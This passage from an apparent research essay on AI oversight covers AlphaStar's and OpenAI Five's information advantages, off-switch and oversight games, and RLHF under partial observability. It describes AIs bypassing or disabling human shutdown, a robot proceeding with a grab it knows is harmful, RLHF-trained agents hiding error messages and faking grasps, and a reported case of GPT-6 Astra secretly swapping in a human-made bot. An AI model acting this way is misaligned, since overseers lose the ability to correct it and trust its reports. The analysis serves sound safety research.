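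The wider view helped these agents, but they were far weaker than the ones that played MaNa, and the Elite bot plays only at about the level of a mid-level human player. Further training might shrink the advantage, judging by DeepMind's two agents from January. A wide view is also not enough to win. Some of the most successful earlier StarCraft bots saw the whole map at once, and others issued tens of thousands of actions a minute, but none had beaten even strong casual players.

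During AlphaStar's training, a component called the value function estimated its chance of winning, and DeepMind gave this component the opponent's observations as well as AlphaStar's own. Agents trained this way won 82% of their games against fixed opponents, compared with 22% for agents whose value function received only their own observations. AlphaStar did not use the value function in real matches. The test differs too much from the camera experiment for a direct comparison, but it shows that training can work much better when whatever judges a system sees more than the system does.

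### OpenAI Five and the question of fairness

OpenAI Five, five agents that played the team game Dota 2 together, had more direct access to the game's numbers than its human opponents. Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019) explain in *Leveling the Playing Field* that the agents could read the remaining health and attack value of every unit in sight at any moment, while a human has to click on the units one by one. If each click and glance took half a second, checking twenty units would take ten seconds, and the first numbers would be out of date by the end. Choi notes that the agents also shared their observations, whereas human teammates have to tell each other what they see.

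In April 2019 OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions. It then won 99.4% of its competitive games during four days of public play, although one team beat it ten times in a row. An earlier version had lost to professionals in 2018 despite having the same kind of access to unit values. These results don't show how much the access helped, because OpenAI Five had it in both its wins and its losses.

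Canaan and colleagues list seven respects in which a match between a human and an AI can be unfair:

- input, the information each side receives;
- output, the actions, speed and precision available to each;
- experience, how much each has practised;
- knowledge, such as opening books that others have compiled;
- computing power;
- psychology, including fatigue and fear;
- common sense, or general knowledge of the world.

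The camera only partly evened out what AlphaStar and human players could see. AlphaStar's agents had also each played the equivalent of up to 200 years of StarCraft before they faced MaNa. Humans have the advantage in common sense. Korzekwa describes suspected AlphaStar accounts on the public ranking system trapping themselves in their own base with their own buildings. Canaan and colleagues conclude that for a match to be completely fair, the AI would essentially have to be a flesh-and-blood human.

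They add that an advantage that seems unfair in a game could be extremely desirable in real-world problems, where there may be more information than people can process. Limiting a leak detector to one room at a time for fairness would make it less useful. Oversight requires human parity, but an overseer can have that without seeing everything the AI sees.

### Agents that play from the screen

AlphaStar's camera only filtered a list of data, but several newer agents play from the same picture a human player sees. *Lumine* (2025), from the technology company ByteDance, describes an agent that receives the screen image five times a second and controls the keyboard and mouse. The agent completed a five-hour storyline in the adventure game Genshin Impact about as efficiently as human players. The agent in *NitroGen* (2026) learned from 40,000 hours of gameplay video from more than 1,000 games.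 In games it had not seen, its success rate was up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than that of models trained from scratch.

Other agents did much worse with the screen alone. In *StarBench* (2025), models that had to turn screenshots directly into mouse and keyboard actions failed almost entirely. They did much better with tools, especially tools that converted the interface into text. But the tools helped with the controls as well as the view, and those models are more than a year old. In *AVA* (Ma, Fu and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's GPT-4o won 81% of small battles in one StarCraft II scenario, but it received a written description and data on each unit as well as the screenshot.

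Researchers have also tried to give humans and AI the same information. *JARVIS-VLA* (2025) hid data that human players don't get, such as exact location, from its agent for the building game Minecraft. For *VideoGameBench* (2025), a person completed the first levels of a few games using only what the models would receive, which showed that the information was sufficient. Elon Musk has proposed a match under stricter limits than AlphaStar's. According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), his company's Grok 5 would play League of Legends against a top team in 2026, seeing the game only through a camera, with average human reaction time and click rate. There seems to be no published result so far.

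*Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes Buddy, an agent that helps developers test games and reads a game's internal state directly. Because the state data often leaves it unclear what is happening on screen, Buddy can also take a snapshot. An overseer looking at the screen might therefore notice a problem that an AI with complete access to the state data misses.

### Opponents and overseers

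MaNa had to beat AlphaStar, but an overseer would only have to understand what it was doing and stop it when necessary. The overseer would not need to match its speed or play well, and could see more than any player. DeepMind published a visualisation of one game that shows AlphaStar's input, some of the actions it was considering and the outcome it predicted. It also shows MaNa's view, including what the fog of war hid from AlphaStar. Someone watching this display can see practically everything AlphaStar sees and more, so the remaining problem is taking in all that information.

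The severity of that problem depends on what the overseer has to stop. At its peak of 495 actions a minute in the second game, AlphaStar made about 41 actions in five seconds. An overseer who needed two seconds to notice, understand, decide and act would be about 16 actions behind. That is too late if one of those actions does the harm, but soon enough to halt an attack that takes half a minute. The later limit of 22 actions in five seconds helps less than it seems to, because AlphaStar could still make many of them in a short burst. A full-map view makes the overseer's job harder when the AI acts in several places, since people can follow only a few things at once.

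In other ways, an overseer has the harder task. An opponent can win without understanding the AI, by finding a trick that works and repeating it. The opponent also learns from the result whether the trick worked, whereas an overseer must recognise a harmful action that may look like good play. So neither AlphaStar's ten wins nor MaNa's win shows whether people could have overseen AlphaStar.

The closest evidence on whether people can follow AlphaStar's play comes from those who played against it without knowing. Korzekwa describes a match in which Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, noticed his opponent doing strange things near the end. He realized only from the replay that it had played oddly throughout and never used the shortcuts skilled players use to select groups of units. He missed some of this during the match because a player can't see an opponent's controls or anything hidden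 in the fog. But Korzekwa had complete replay files and plenty of time, and still found it hard to tell which of AlphaStar's and the professionals' actions were important. He thought several months of studying the game and writing his own analysis software might get him closer to an answer.

Even a perfect view of the match may leave out what the overseer most needs to know. *AI Made StarCraft Bot Swaps In Human Made Bot In Tournament* (Kotzer, 2026) reports on StarSkirmish, an arena where language models write programs that play the original StarCraft. After a series of losses, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra downloaded Stardust, a leading human-made program, and added it to its own entry. The arena's creator restored Astra's earlier code. Someone watching only the battles might have noticed Astra playing better, but would have had to look at the code to learn why.

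DeepMind's two accounts and Korzekwa's analysis did not measure how well spectators could follow AlphaStar. Ma and colleagues asked experts, including professional players, to evaluate their agents' decisions. The experts judged the language models' decisions to be more human-like than those of agents trained by trial and error, but human-like decisions can still come too fast for anyone to check.

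A direct test would be fairly simple. Researchers could show people replays of a full-map agent and a camera agent of equal strength and speed, pausing them at random moments to ask where the AI is acting and what it will do next. They could also plant a harmful order in some games and time how long viewers take to stop the AI. If viewers did equally well with both agents, the wider view would not be what makes such play hard to oversee.

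## When an AI that sees more has reason to defer to a human

An overseer who notices a problem in time can stop it only if the system lets her. An AI agent with wide access to a company's computers might be able to act without asking, or to disable whatever would switch it off. Researchers have used small games to work out when an AI would have reason to defer, which means letting the human decide whether it acts or shuts down. The answer depends on what each side knows that the other doesn't, so a wider view can make an AI defer more or less.

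### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled a single decision by a robot that tries to do what is best for a human without knowing exactly what she values. The robot is considering one action, worth *U* to her, where *U* may be negative. It has three moves:

- act at once and bypass the human, for a payoff of *U*;
- switch itself off, for a payoff of 0;
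- propose the action and wait, so that the human either allows it (*U*) or switches the robot off (0).

The human knows *U*, while the robot has only a probability distribution over it. A rational human allows the action when *U* is at least 0 and stops it otherwise. By waiting, the robot therefore gets the good outcomes and replaces the bad ones with 0:

*E*[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(*E*[*U*], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two moves. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks *U* could be positive or negative.

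In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth works through an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking is worth something between −40 and 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If Rob instead thinks the value lies between −10 and 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob still has a reason to ask, but a much weaker one.

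An assistant that had read all of Alice's emails and past bookings would probably be more like the second Rob. A designer could deliberately try to keep the assistant unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants is less useful to the human, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

### When the human can be wrong

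The robot's reason to wait also depends on the human choosing well. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and say it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. Wängberg and colleagues' *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that, for any pattern of robot beliefs and human errors, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

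Neth calculates how few errors it can take. Suppose Alice's answer is misleading with probability *ε*, because the line is noisy, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. For the confident Rob, asking is then worth 40.5 − 41*ε*. This falls below the 40 from booking at once when *ε* exceeds about 1.2%. The same calculation for the less confident Rob gives 18 − 26*ε*, which stays above 10 until *ε* reaches about 31%. When the action looks good on average, the highest error rate at which the AI still defers is

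*ε*\* = (value of waiting for a perfect human − value of acting at once) / *E*[|*U*|]

So an AI that learns more about what Alice wants may stop deferring to her even though she is as reliable as before.

An uptake gap can produce such errors. An overseer who has read only a tenth of the relevant material will sometimes reject a proposal that she would have approved with more time to read. An AI that expects this has a reason to bypass her, even if she had access to all the material.

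According to work by Milli, Hadfield-Menell and others, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), an AI that acts on people's underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions when they are not perfectly rational. This may be a reason for an AI to overrule a person who is probably mistaken. Neth replies that this depends on the AI's prior beliefs. The off-switch game was attractive because it seemed to spare designers the difficult job of specifying human preferences correctly. If people can send misleading signals, designers must instead give the AI sensible prior beliefs about those preferences, which is presumably just as hard.

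Neth also distinguishes deferring from learning. If Alice's answers are wrong 2% of the time, the confident Rob would book the hotel whatever she said, so listening to her is worth 40, the same as not asking, while obeying her is worth only about 39.7. An AI that has no objection to feedback can therefore still have a reason not to be bound by it.

### Adding private observations

In the original game, the human knows everything the AI knows, plus her own preferences. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption, because the AIs that people most need to be able to shut down may have a great deal of private information. Their version has five steps:

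1. Chance picks a state *S*, which includes everything that affects the payoff. Both players know how likely each state is.
2. The human receives an observation *O*ᴴ and the AI receives *O*ᴬ. Either may reveal only part of the state.
3. The AI acts, waits or turns itself off.
4. If the AI has waited, the human lets it act or turns it off.
5. Both players receive the same payoff, which depends on the state and on whether the action happened.

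A policy specifies a player's move for every observation the player might receive. Garber and colleagues look for the optimal policy pair, the human policy and AI policy that together have the highest expected payoff.

The players in this game make perfect use of their observations, so anything that only the AI observes creates an access gap. The simplest way to represent an uptake gap is to exclude from *O*ᴴ anything the human can't take in. A log file she has no time to read then counts the same as one she never received.

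### The File Deletion Game

In Garber and colleagues' main example, a human wants an AI's help to delete some files. Her operating system is equally likely to be version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The AI obtains some code from another agent and checks it. The code is equally likely to be legacy code, which works only on version 1.0, or modern code, which works only on version 2.0. Only the AI knows which it is. Leaving the code unused pays 0, and running it pays the following:

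| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

The −5 is for modern code crashing the older system. Legacy code fails harmlessly on the newer one.

If the AI always waits, the human refuses on version 1.0, because running the code would have an average payoff of (3 − 5)/2 = −1. She agrees on version 2.0, where the average payoff would be (−1 + 5)/2 = 2. The two versions are equally likely, so the expected payoff is 1.

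The human's refusal on version 1.0 avoids the −5 but also gives up the +3. The AI can recover that +3 by running legacy code without asking and waiting only when the code is modern. The payoff is then

(3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 7/4

No other policy pair does as well. The human is perfectly rational and the AI shares her goals exactly, but the AI still bypasses her half the time.

They could do better by talking. If the AI told her the type of code, she could approve only the code that matched her system. The payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the AI could always defer. If she told the AI her version number instead, the payoff would also be 2, but the AI would never need to defer. A designer who measured only the payoff would have no reason to choose the first arrangement, in which the human makes the decision.

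### When the human has nothing to add

Garber and colleagues call the human's observations redundant when they add nothing about the state to what the AI's observations already reveal:

*P*(*S* | *O*ᴬ, *O*ᴴ) = *P*(*S* | *O*ᴬ)

If the human's observations are redundant, there is an optimal policy pair in which the AI never waits, because the human has no information with which to correct it. If the AI's observations are redundant instead, there is an optimal pair in which it always waits, even if the human sees only part of the state.

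An AI with better sensors can still have reason to defer to a human. Better sensors alone don't make her observations redundant, because the state includes her preferences. A heating controller could measure the temperature of every room in a hospital to a hundredth of a degree, but those measurements would not show how cold the manager would let the offices get to save money for the wards, so she would still have information the controller lacks. Similarly, in the File Deletion Game, a more detailed analysis of the code would not reveal which operating system the human has.

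The human is more likely to have nothing to add when the AI observes both her and the machinery. An AI that reads a manager's messages and the records of her past decisions might predict her wishes so well that asking her would add little. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation of their game, in which the human's use of the off switch is the robot's only source of information about its objective. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide. Giving an AI access to the manager's inbox could therefore weaken its reason to defer more than giving it many more temperature sensors would.

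An AI that does not ask the human may still stop when she would want it to. Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure such an AI shuts down whenever a vigilant human would have requested it. One is that the AI knows what the human has observed. Wider observation can help the AI meet this condition, but the human then relies on the AI's prediction of her decision.

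### How informing the human can reduce deference

When the human and the AI each know something the other doesn't, telling the human more or the AI less can, counterintuitively, make the AI defer less. Garber and colleagues found examples of both. They also prove that better information never lowers the payoff of the best policy pair, though it can make the AI defer either more or less often.

The first counterexample is a File Deletion Game with three equally likely versions of the operating system. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and again only the AI knows which.

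| | Type A code | Type B code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

At first, the human sees only the first digit of her version number. If that digit is 1, running either type of code would lose money on average, so she refuses. If it is 2, she agrees. The AI does best by waiting every time, which gives an expected payoff of (3 + 3)/6 = 1.

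Now the human sees the full version number. In the best policy pair, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on versions 1.1 and 2.0. The AI waits when it has type B code, but runs type A code without asking. Type B contributes 3 + 3 and type A contributes 1 − 2 + 3, so the expected payoff rises to 8/6, or 4/3, but the AI waits only half the time.

The AI stops asking because the human's new policy suits only one type of code. With type B, the policy blocks the loss of 5 and allows the gain of 3 on version 1.1. With type A, it would block a gain of 1 and allow a loss of 2. The AI can recover that gain by acting without asking, but it can't prevent the loss without giving up the gain of 3 on version 2.0. A designer could still require the AI to ask every time. Showing the human the full version number would then raise the payoff from 1 to 7/6, which is 1/6 less than the best pair of policies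 achieves.

In the second counterexample, an assistant fixes bugs but sometimes introduces new ones. For a novice programmer, its help is worth 2, 3 or 4, depending on whether the code has few, some or many bugs. For an expert, it is worth −4, −1 or 2. All six cases are equally likely, and only the human knows her own skill. An assistant that can distinguish all three levels waits for the human when there are few or some bugs, and acts alone when there are many, because both kinds of programmer then benefit. Its expected payoff is 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it acts alone in both cases, and the expected payoff falls to 5/3. Narrowing the AI's view doubles the share of cases in which it bypasses the human, from one third to two thirds.

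Giving an AI a limited way to communicate can also make it defer less. Garber and colleagues construct a game in which an AI with three possible observations always waits for the human if it can't send messages. If it can send one of two messages, it waits after only two of the observations and uses the messages to tell the human which one it made. It decides alone after the third, and the game can be set up so that the other two are arbitrarily rare. With three messages, it can go back to always waiting. Similarly, adding a two-colour warning light to a system could leave the human with fewer decisions.

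Garber and colleagues find that these results also hold when the human ignores the AI's behaviour, including what its waiting implies, and relies only on her own observation. Informing her can still make the AI defer less, and it can even lower the payoff, which may give the AI an incentive to keep her uninformed. The counterexamples show that these effects are possible, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in practice.

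### A robot that knows the shelf is failing

The AI's decision to ask can inform the human, but only if she knows when it would ask. Tong's *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) examines what can happen when she doesn't. Its game uses the moves from Overman and Bayati's *The Oversight Game* (2025), in which the AI either goes ahead or asks, while the human decides whether to trust or oversee it. She can intervene only if the AI asks.

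Tong's main example is a warehouse robot that proposes to grab an item from a high shelf at speed. Its depth cameras and force sensors have detected that a shelf bracket has partly collapsed. The operator on the floor can't read the sensors. The robot, for its part, doesn't know how much she values speed and safety. The possible outcomes are as follows:

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the shelf is sound | Probability if the bracket is failing |
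|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1000 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Item drops | −700 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Normal pick | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Faster pick, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Pick 30% faster | +500 | 0.80 | 0 |

Multiplying the values by the probabilities gives an expected payoff of +430 for a sound shelf and −840 for a failing one. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the proposal is hazardous, so she expects

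0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49

She therefore trusts the robot. She would oversee it only if she put the chance of a hazard above 430/(430 + 840), or about 34%. The robot expects her to trust it even if it asks, so asking would only lower the team's payoff by 100. It therefore goes ahead with a grab that it knows is harmful.

Tong's solution is to make the robot's request credible. Suppose the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, and the operator knows this. A request then raises her estimate of the probability of a hazard from 30% to 100%. The expected payoff of going ahead falls to −840, so she stops the robot.

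The robot must still decide whether asking is worthwhile, because some operators might accept the grab even with a failing bracket. In the example, the robot estimates a 50% chance that this operator would want to stop. Asking is worthwhile if that chance is above 100/840, or about 12%. The average gain over never asking is 0.30 × (0.50 × 840 − 100) = 96 per decision.

A single request puts the operator on equal footing with the robot for this decision, because it gives her the information she needs in time to act. She doesn't need to see the sensor data or understand brackets. The robot's wider view then helps oversight, because the robot can detect a danger she would have missed.

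Tong notes that requests can also be informative because they are scarce. Bayes' rule gives an idea of how scarce they need to be. If the robot asks about every hazardous proposal and a share *f* of the safe ones, the probability of a hazard after a request is

*q* / (*q* + (1 − *q*) × *f*)

where *q* is the operator's initial estimate. With *q* at 30%, she would still stop the robot if it asked about as many as 84% of the safe proposals. But if only one proposal in fifty were hazardous, she would stop it only if *f* were below about 4%. With a more reliable robot, a fairly small number of needless requests could lead her to disregard them all.

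The same failure can happen with software. In Tong's second example, a chief executive without technical training oversees a coding agent that wants to rewrite the login system. The agent has read the code and found a hidden timing error that the change would expose, which would make logins fail intermittently. The executive can't assess this risk, and if the agent asks for approval of everything, this request won't worry her.

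Even without a credible request, the operator may eventually learn from experience. In the warehouse, a hazardous grab has a 90% chance of toppling the stack or dropping the item, and neither ever happens with a sound shelf, so the first such accident removes all doubt. When outcomes are more ambiguous, the average number of harmful actions before she starts overseeing is roughly *L*/*η*, where *L* is the distance her belief must move to reach the threshold and *η* is the average amount of evidence in each outcome. Learning this way requires visible harm, and it comes too late if the first accident is irreversible.

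The robot could instead start asking only about hazards and let the operator learn what its requests mean. Tong models an operator who responds one round late. The first request results in a loss of 100 and doesn't prevent the grab, but she intervenes from the next round on.

### If the AI's goals are wrong

The off-switch games and Tong's model all assume that the human and the AI share goals. When an optimal policy has the AI act alone, that is because acting alone raises the human's expected payoff. By that standard, the AI that runs legacy code without asking serves her well. Garber and colleagues respond that a payoff function may not capture everything she wants, so a policy that maximises it may not be best for her.

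People also want an off switch in case the AI has the wrong goals. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, argues that its purpose is to work when all other assurances have failed. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game. In it, an AI tries to maximise a human's reward while learning what that reward is.)

Carey imagines an AI with a 10% chance of having a sign error in its reward function. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is worth 2 or −50 with equal probability, depending on her preferences. An AI with the sign error values the risky action at 2 or +54, so it always takes that action and ignores any instruction to shut down. She therefore loses 50 in 5% of cases, or 2.5 on average, which is more than she could gain from the other cases. Although the AI is uncertain about her preferences, as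 recommended in the analysis of the off-switch game, it has no uncertainty about the part of its reward function that is wrong.

If the AI's designers hard-code it to obey the shutdown instruction, the human can secure an average payoff of 0.9. But this protection fails if the AI can avoid the situations in which the button works.

Different goals would also undermine Tong's credible request. If the robot's reward depended only on speed, it would have no reason to report the bracket, and the operator could no longer take its silence as a sign that the shelf was sound. When the AI shares the human's goals, its private information can at worst go to waste, but an AI with different goals could use that information against the human.

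In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes ranking deference above the task. The AI's reward is a weighted sum of five parts: deference, keeping the off switch usable, truthfulness, avoiding irreversible effects, and the task. The weight on deference is so large that no gain on the other parts can outweigh a loss of deference. Nayebi proves that such an AI waits for the human regardless of what each of them can see, so giving the human more information can't make the AI wait less.

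In the File Deletion Game without messages, this AI would accept a payoff of 1 instead of 7/4. If it could truthfully tell the human which type of code it had, she could get a payoff of 2 and still make the final decision.

But Nayebi shows that an AI can defer perfectly and still do harm on average, and that deference isn't necessary for an AI to be beneficial. To guarantee that the human doesn't lose on average, he assumes, among other things, that she turns the AI off whenever her information suggests that this would be better. An overseer with too much to read may fail to do so. A real system may also learn these priorities imperfectly. Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation in that case, but the bound depends on how large the system's errors are.

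### Longer horizons and real decision-makers

Shutting the AI down prevents only a single action in a one-step game, but over many steps it can also prevent everything the AI would have done later. Thornley proves in *The Shutdown Problem* that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, agents often try to cause or prevent the pressing of their shutdown button, and that more patient agents will give up more to do so. Tong's model has many rounds, but each shutdown lasts only one round, and the AI's actions don't affect later situations.

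Real AI systems may also reason differently from the players in these games. Neth points out that nothing in the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Even an AI that did reason in roughly this way might give extra weight to the worst case, and such an agent sometimes prefers to avoid information. Human overseers are also unlikely to find an optimal policy pair by intuition, because Garber and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly.

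These games also have no intervention window. The situation stays the same while the AI waits, as when a system seeks approval before it acts. That may be realistic for the warehouse robot, because the shelf will probably hold for another few minutes. But if the robot discovers the failing bracket only after it has begun to pull, the operator may have only a second to respond, and even a perfectly credible request would come too late.

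## Training an AI on ratings from people who see less

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used human ratings to train a simulated robot hand to grasp objects. Evaluators watched video clips of its attempts and chose the better ones. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the hand learned to position itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to judge.

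The evaluators had an access gap because the simulator tracked the distance between the hand and the object, but the video lost most of that information. In the games about deference, the AI has its goals before play begins. Here the ratings determined what the hand learned to do, so it learned behaviour that the evaluators had mistakenly approved.

Researchers call this method reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, by Christiano, Leike and colleagues, describes the version used to train the robot hand. A person, the rater, compares two short clips of an AI's behaviour and picks the better one. A program called the reward model learns from many such choices to predict what raters prefer. The AI then learns by trial and error to get high scores from the reward model, and the rater compares clips of the new behaviour. A simulated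 robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time, and about 70 hours of practice.

Companies later used RLHF to train chatbots such as ChatGPT. The people who rate a chatbot's answers often see less than the chatbot does. For example, someone who gives an answer a thumbs-up may never have seen the web pages it was based on. By contrast, AlphaStar's training worked far better when the component that estimated its chances of winning had more information than AlphaStar itself.

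### Rewarding what the rater believes

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out what RLHF teaches an AI when the AI observes the full state and the rater doesn't. Let *s* be a sequence of states and *G(s)* its return, meaning its total value to the rater. She sees only the observations *O(s)*. From these she forms a belief *B*, which gives a probability to each sequence *s′* that might have produced them. The return she expects, or the observed return, is

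*G*ₒ(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s′* | *O(s)*) × *G(s′)*, summed over all *s′*

Her choices between clips depend on these observed returns. She prefers clip 1 to clip 2 with probability

*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β* × (*G*ₒ(*s*₁) − *G*ₒ(*s*₂))))

where a larger *β* means that she chooses more consistently. Ordinary RLHF assumes that she saw everything. Given enough comparisons, the reward model therefore learns *G*ₒ instead of *G*, and the AI learns to do what looks best to her.

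Suppose a real grasp is worth 1 and a miss is worth 0, and a rater who sees the hand in front of the ball is 80% sure the hand has grasped it. If a real grasp looks the same on video, grasping the ball and only appearing to grasp it both have an observed return of 0.8. Training on these ratings then gives the AI no incentive to actually grasp the ball, which is harder.

The rater can err in either direction. Lang and colleagues define the overestimation error *E*⁺ and the underestimation error *E*⁻ of a sequence as

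*E*⁺(*s*) = max(0, *G*ₒ(*s*) − *G(s)*)

*E*⁻(*s*) = max(0, *G(s)* − *G*ₒ(*s*))

They then define two kinds of bad behaviour by comparing the AI's policy with a reference policy, usually the one that is truly best for the human. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if, compared with the reference policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. It shows *overjustification* if it has a lower average underestimation error than the reference policy but is worth less to the human. Neither definition requires the AI to intend anything.

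Overjustification can be harmful even though it leaves the rater better informed. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly one-hour meeting telling an advisor about last week's work. The student could have explained the work in fifteen minutes and then discussed what to do next. The advisor learns more from the longer explanation, but they have no time left to plan.

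Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these problems must appear under certain conditions. Each state must always produce the same observation. The policy that training selects must look best to the rater without being truly best, and the truly best policy it is compared with must not look best. The reason is that, on average over a policy's behaviour,

observed return − true return = overestimation error − underestimation error

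A policy's observed return minus its true return equals the amount raters overestimate it minus the amount they underestimate it. The trained policy has a higher observed return and a lower true return than the best policy, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. Raters must therefore overestimate the trained policy more, or underestimate it less, than the best policy. More overestimation together with a higher observed return is called deceptive inflation, and less underestimation together with a lower true return is called overjustification.

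The theorem doesn't apply to a rater who knows exactly how the AI behaves and reasons perfectly about it. Her ratings would be right on average even if she observed nothing. The problem arises because real raters have to guess what the AI did, and training rewards the AI for exploiting wrong guesses.

### Hidden errors and needless detail

Lang and colleagues illustrate both problems with an AI that installs software while a rater reads only the log. In the first example, the AI installs graphics drivers, which the rater values at 1, and can then try to install CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. Success adds another 10 and failure subtracts 5. The AI can also add a short instruction to its command that suppresses error messages, so that a failure leaves no trace in the log. The rater would subtract 1 more for a failure hidden this way.

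If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the AI may have stopped after the drivers, or it may have failed and hidden the error. Suppose the installation succeeds half the time and the rater considers these two explanations equally likely. Lang and colleagues' formulas then give the following average returns:

| After installing the drivers, the AI | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|
| stops | 1 | −2 |
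| tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training therefore teaches the AI to hide errors, a behavior called deceptive inflation. A visible failure has a return of −4, but this rater estimates the return of a hidden one at −2. Hiding errors would keep earning the AI a better rating unless she were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors concealed a failure.

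But a rater's suspicion can cause overjustification. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the drivers. A rater who is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure will penalise it for stopping. The AI then learns to attempt the installation with full logging to show that it isn't hiding anything, even though this gives an average return of −2.5 and stopping would give 1.

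In the second example, the AI installs the programming language Python and then has the option of installing NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default, the log records only errors, so silence could mean that NumPy is installed or that the AI skipped it. The AI can also produce a verbose log, which proves success but costs the rater 1 because she doesn't want to read it. NumPy is worth 5, a failed attempt costs 1, and attempts succeed half the time. Leaving out the value of Python, the returns are:

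| The AI's choice | True return | Observed, if silence suggests a 10% chance of success | Observed, if silence suggests a 90% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skip NumPy | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install it with the default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install it with a verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The default installation is best, but the AI doesn't choose it at any level of rater trust. It produces verbose logs when trust is below 30%, and above that it skips NumPy and takes credit for work it hasn't done. An organisation therefore can't solve this just by telling its raters to be more sceptical or more trusting. In a real system, verbose logs would also take up a rater's attention, so an AI that closed an access gap this way could create an uptake gap.

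When Lang and colleagues trained simulated AIs on these tasks, their behaviour switched at almost exactly the levels of trust that the theory predicts. But the raters were also simulated and followed the model's assumptions perfectly.

### Correcting for what the rater couldn't see

If developers knew what the rater believed on seeing each log, they could take this into account when fitting the reward model. Lang and colleagues tried this in four cases as a proof of concept:

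| Task | Chance of success | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF that models the rater's belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% | 50% hidden failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 10% | 90% hidden failure | Tries CUDA and logs errors | Stops after the drivers (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 90% installed | Skips NumPy | Installs with default log (best) |
| NumPy | 50% | 10% installed | Installs with verbose log | Installs with default log (best) |

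Ordinary RLHF found the best policy in none of the four cases, while the corrected version found it in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes, the second CUDA case, to luck, because the rater's choices didn't contain enough information to guarantee finding the best policy.

The missing information is about successful CUDA installations, where the log looks the same whether or not the AI would have hidden an error. If the rater thinks these two possibilities are equally likely, her choices reveal only the average value she places on them. The true values are both 10, but values of −10 for the honest method and 30 for the secretive one would lead to the same choices. A reward model that learned the second pair would teach the AI to hide errors, and more ratings from her wouldn't correct it.

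In general, adding a function *G′* to the true return makes no difference to the rater's choices if

Σ *B*(*s′* | *o*) × *G′*(*s′*) = 0 for every observation *o*

Lang and colleagues use the term *ambiguity* for the set of all such functions that could arise from rewards on individual states. It can be large enough that some return functions consistent with the ratings lead to worse behaviour than ordinary RLHF does. But an incomplete view doesn't always leave ambiguity. In the NumPy example, a silent log also has two explanations. The developer can infer how much the rater values stopping after Python from her choices about other logs, and then work out the value of a silent success from the average value of the two explanations. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

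The harder problem is finding out what a rater believes. Nobody forms a probability distribution over every state a computer might have passed through. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If developers know that the rater thought the hand had grasped the ball, they can attribute her approval to grasping rather than to hovering in front of the camera.

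This approach can also represent an uptake gap. Lang and Forré give the example of a rater who can read an entire attempted proof but lacks the expertise to tell whether it is correct. She has a false belief about a feature of the proof, and the same correction applies if developers can identify that belief. To identify it, Lang and Forré suggest adapting large AI models whose internal representations may include the features people use. Their work is theoretical, and they leave testing the idea to others.

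*RLHS* (2025) describes a separate problem, in which people mispredict what will happen after they act on an AI's advice. Showing them more of what the AI sees now may not help with that. Other ways to reduce the rater's disadvantage include combining a few ratings based on a full view, which are harder to collect, with many that are easier to collect, and letting raters question the AI.

### When an AI hides things to help

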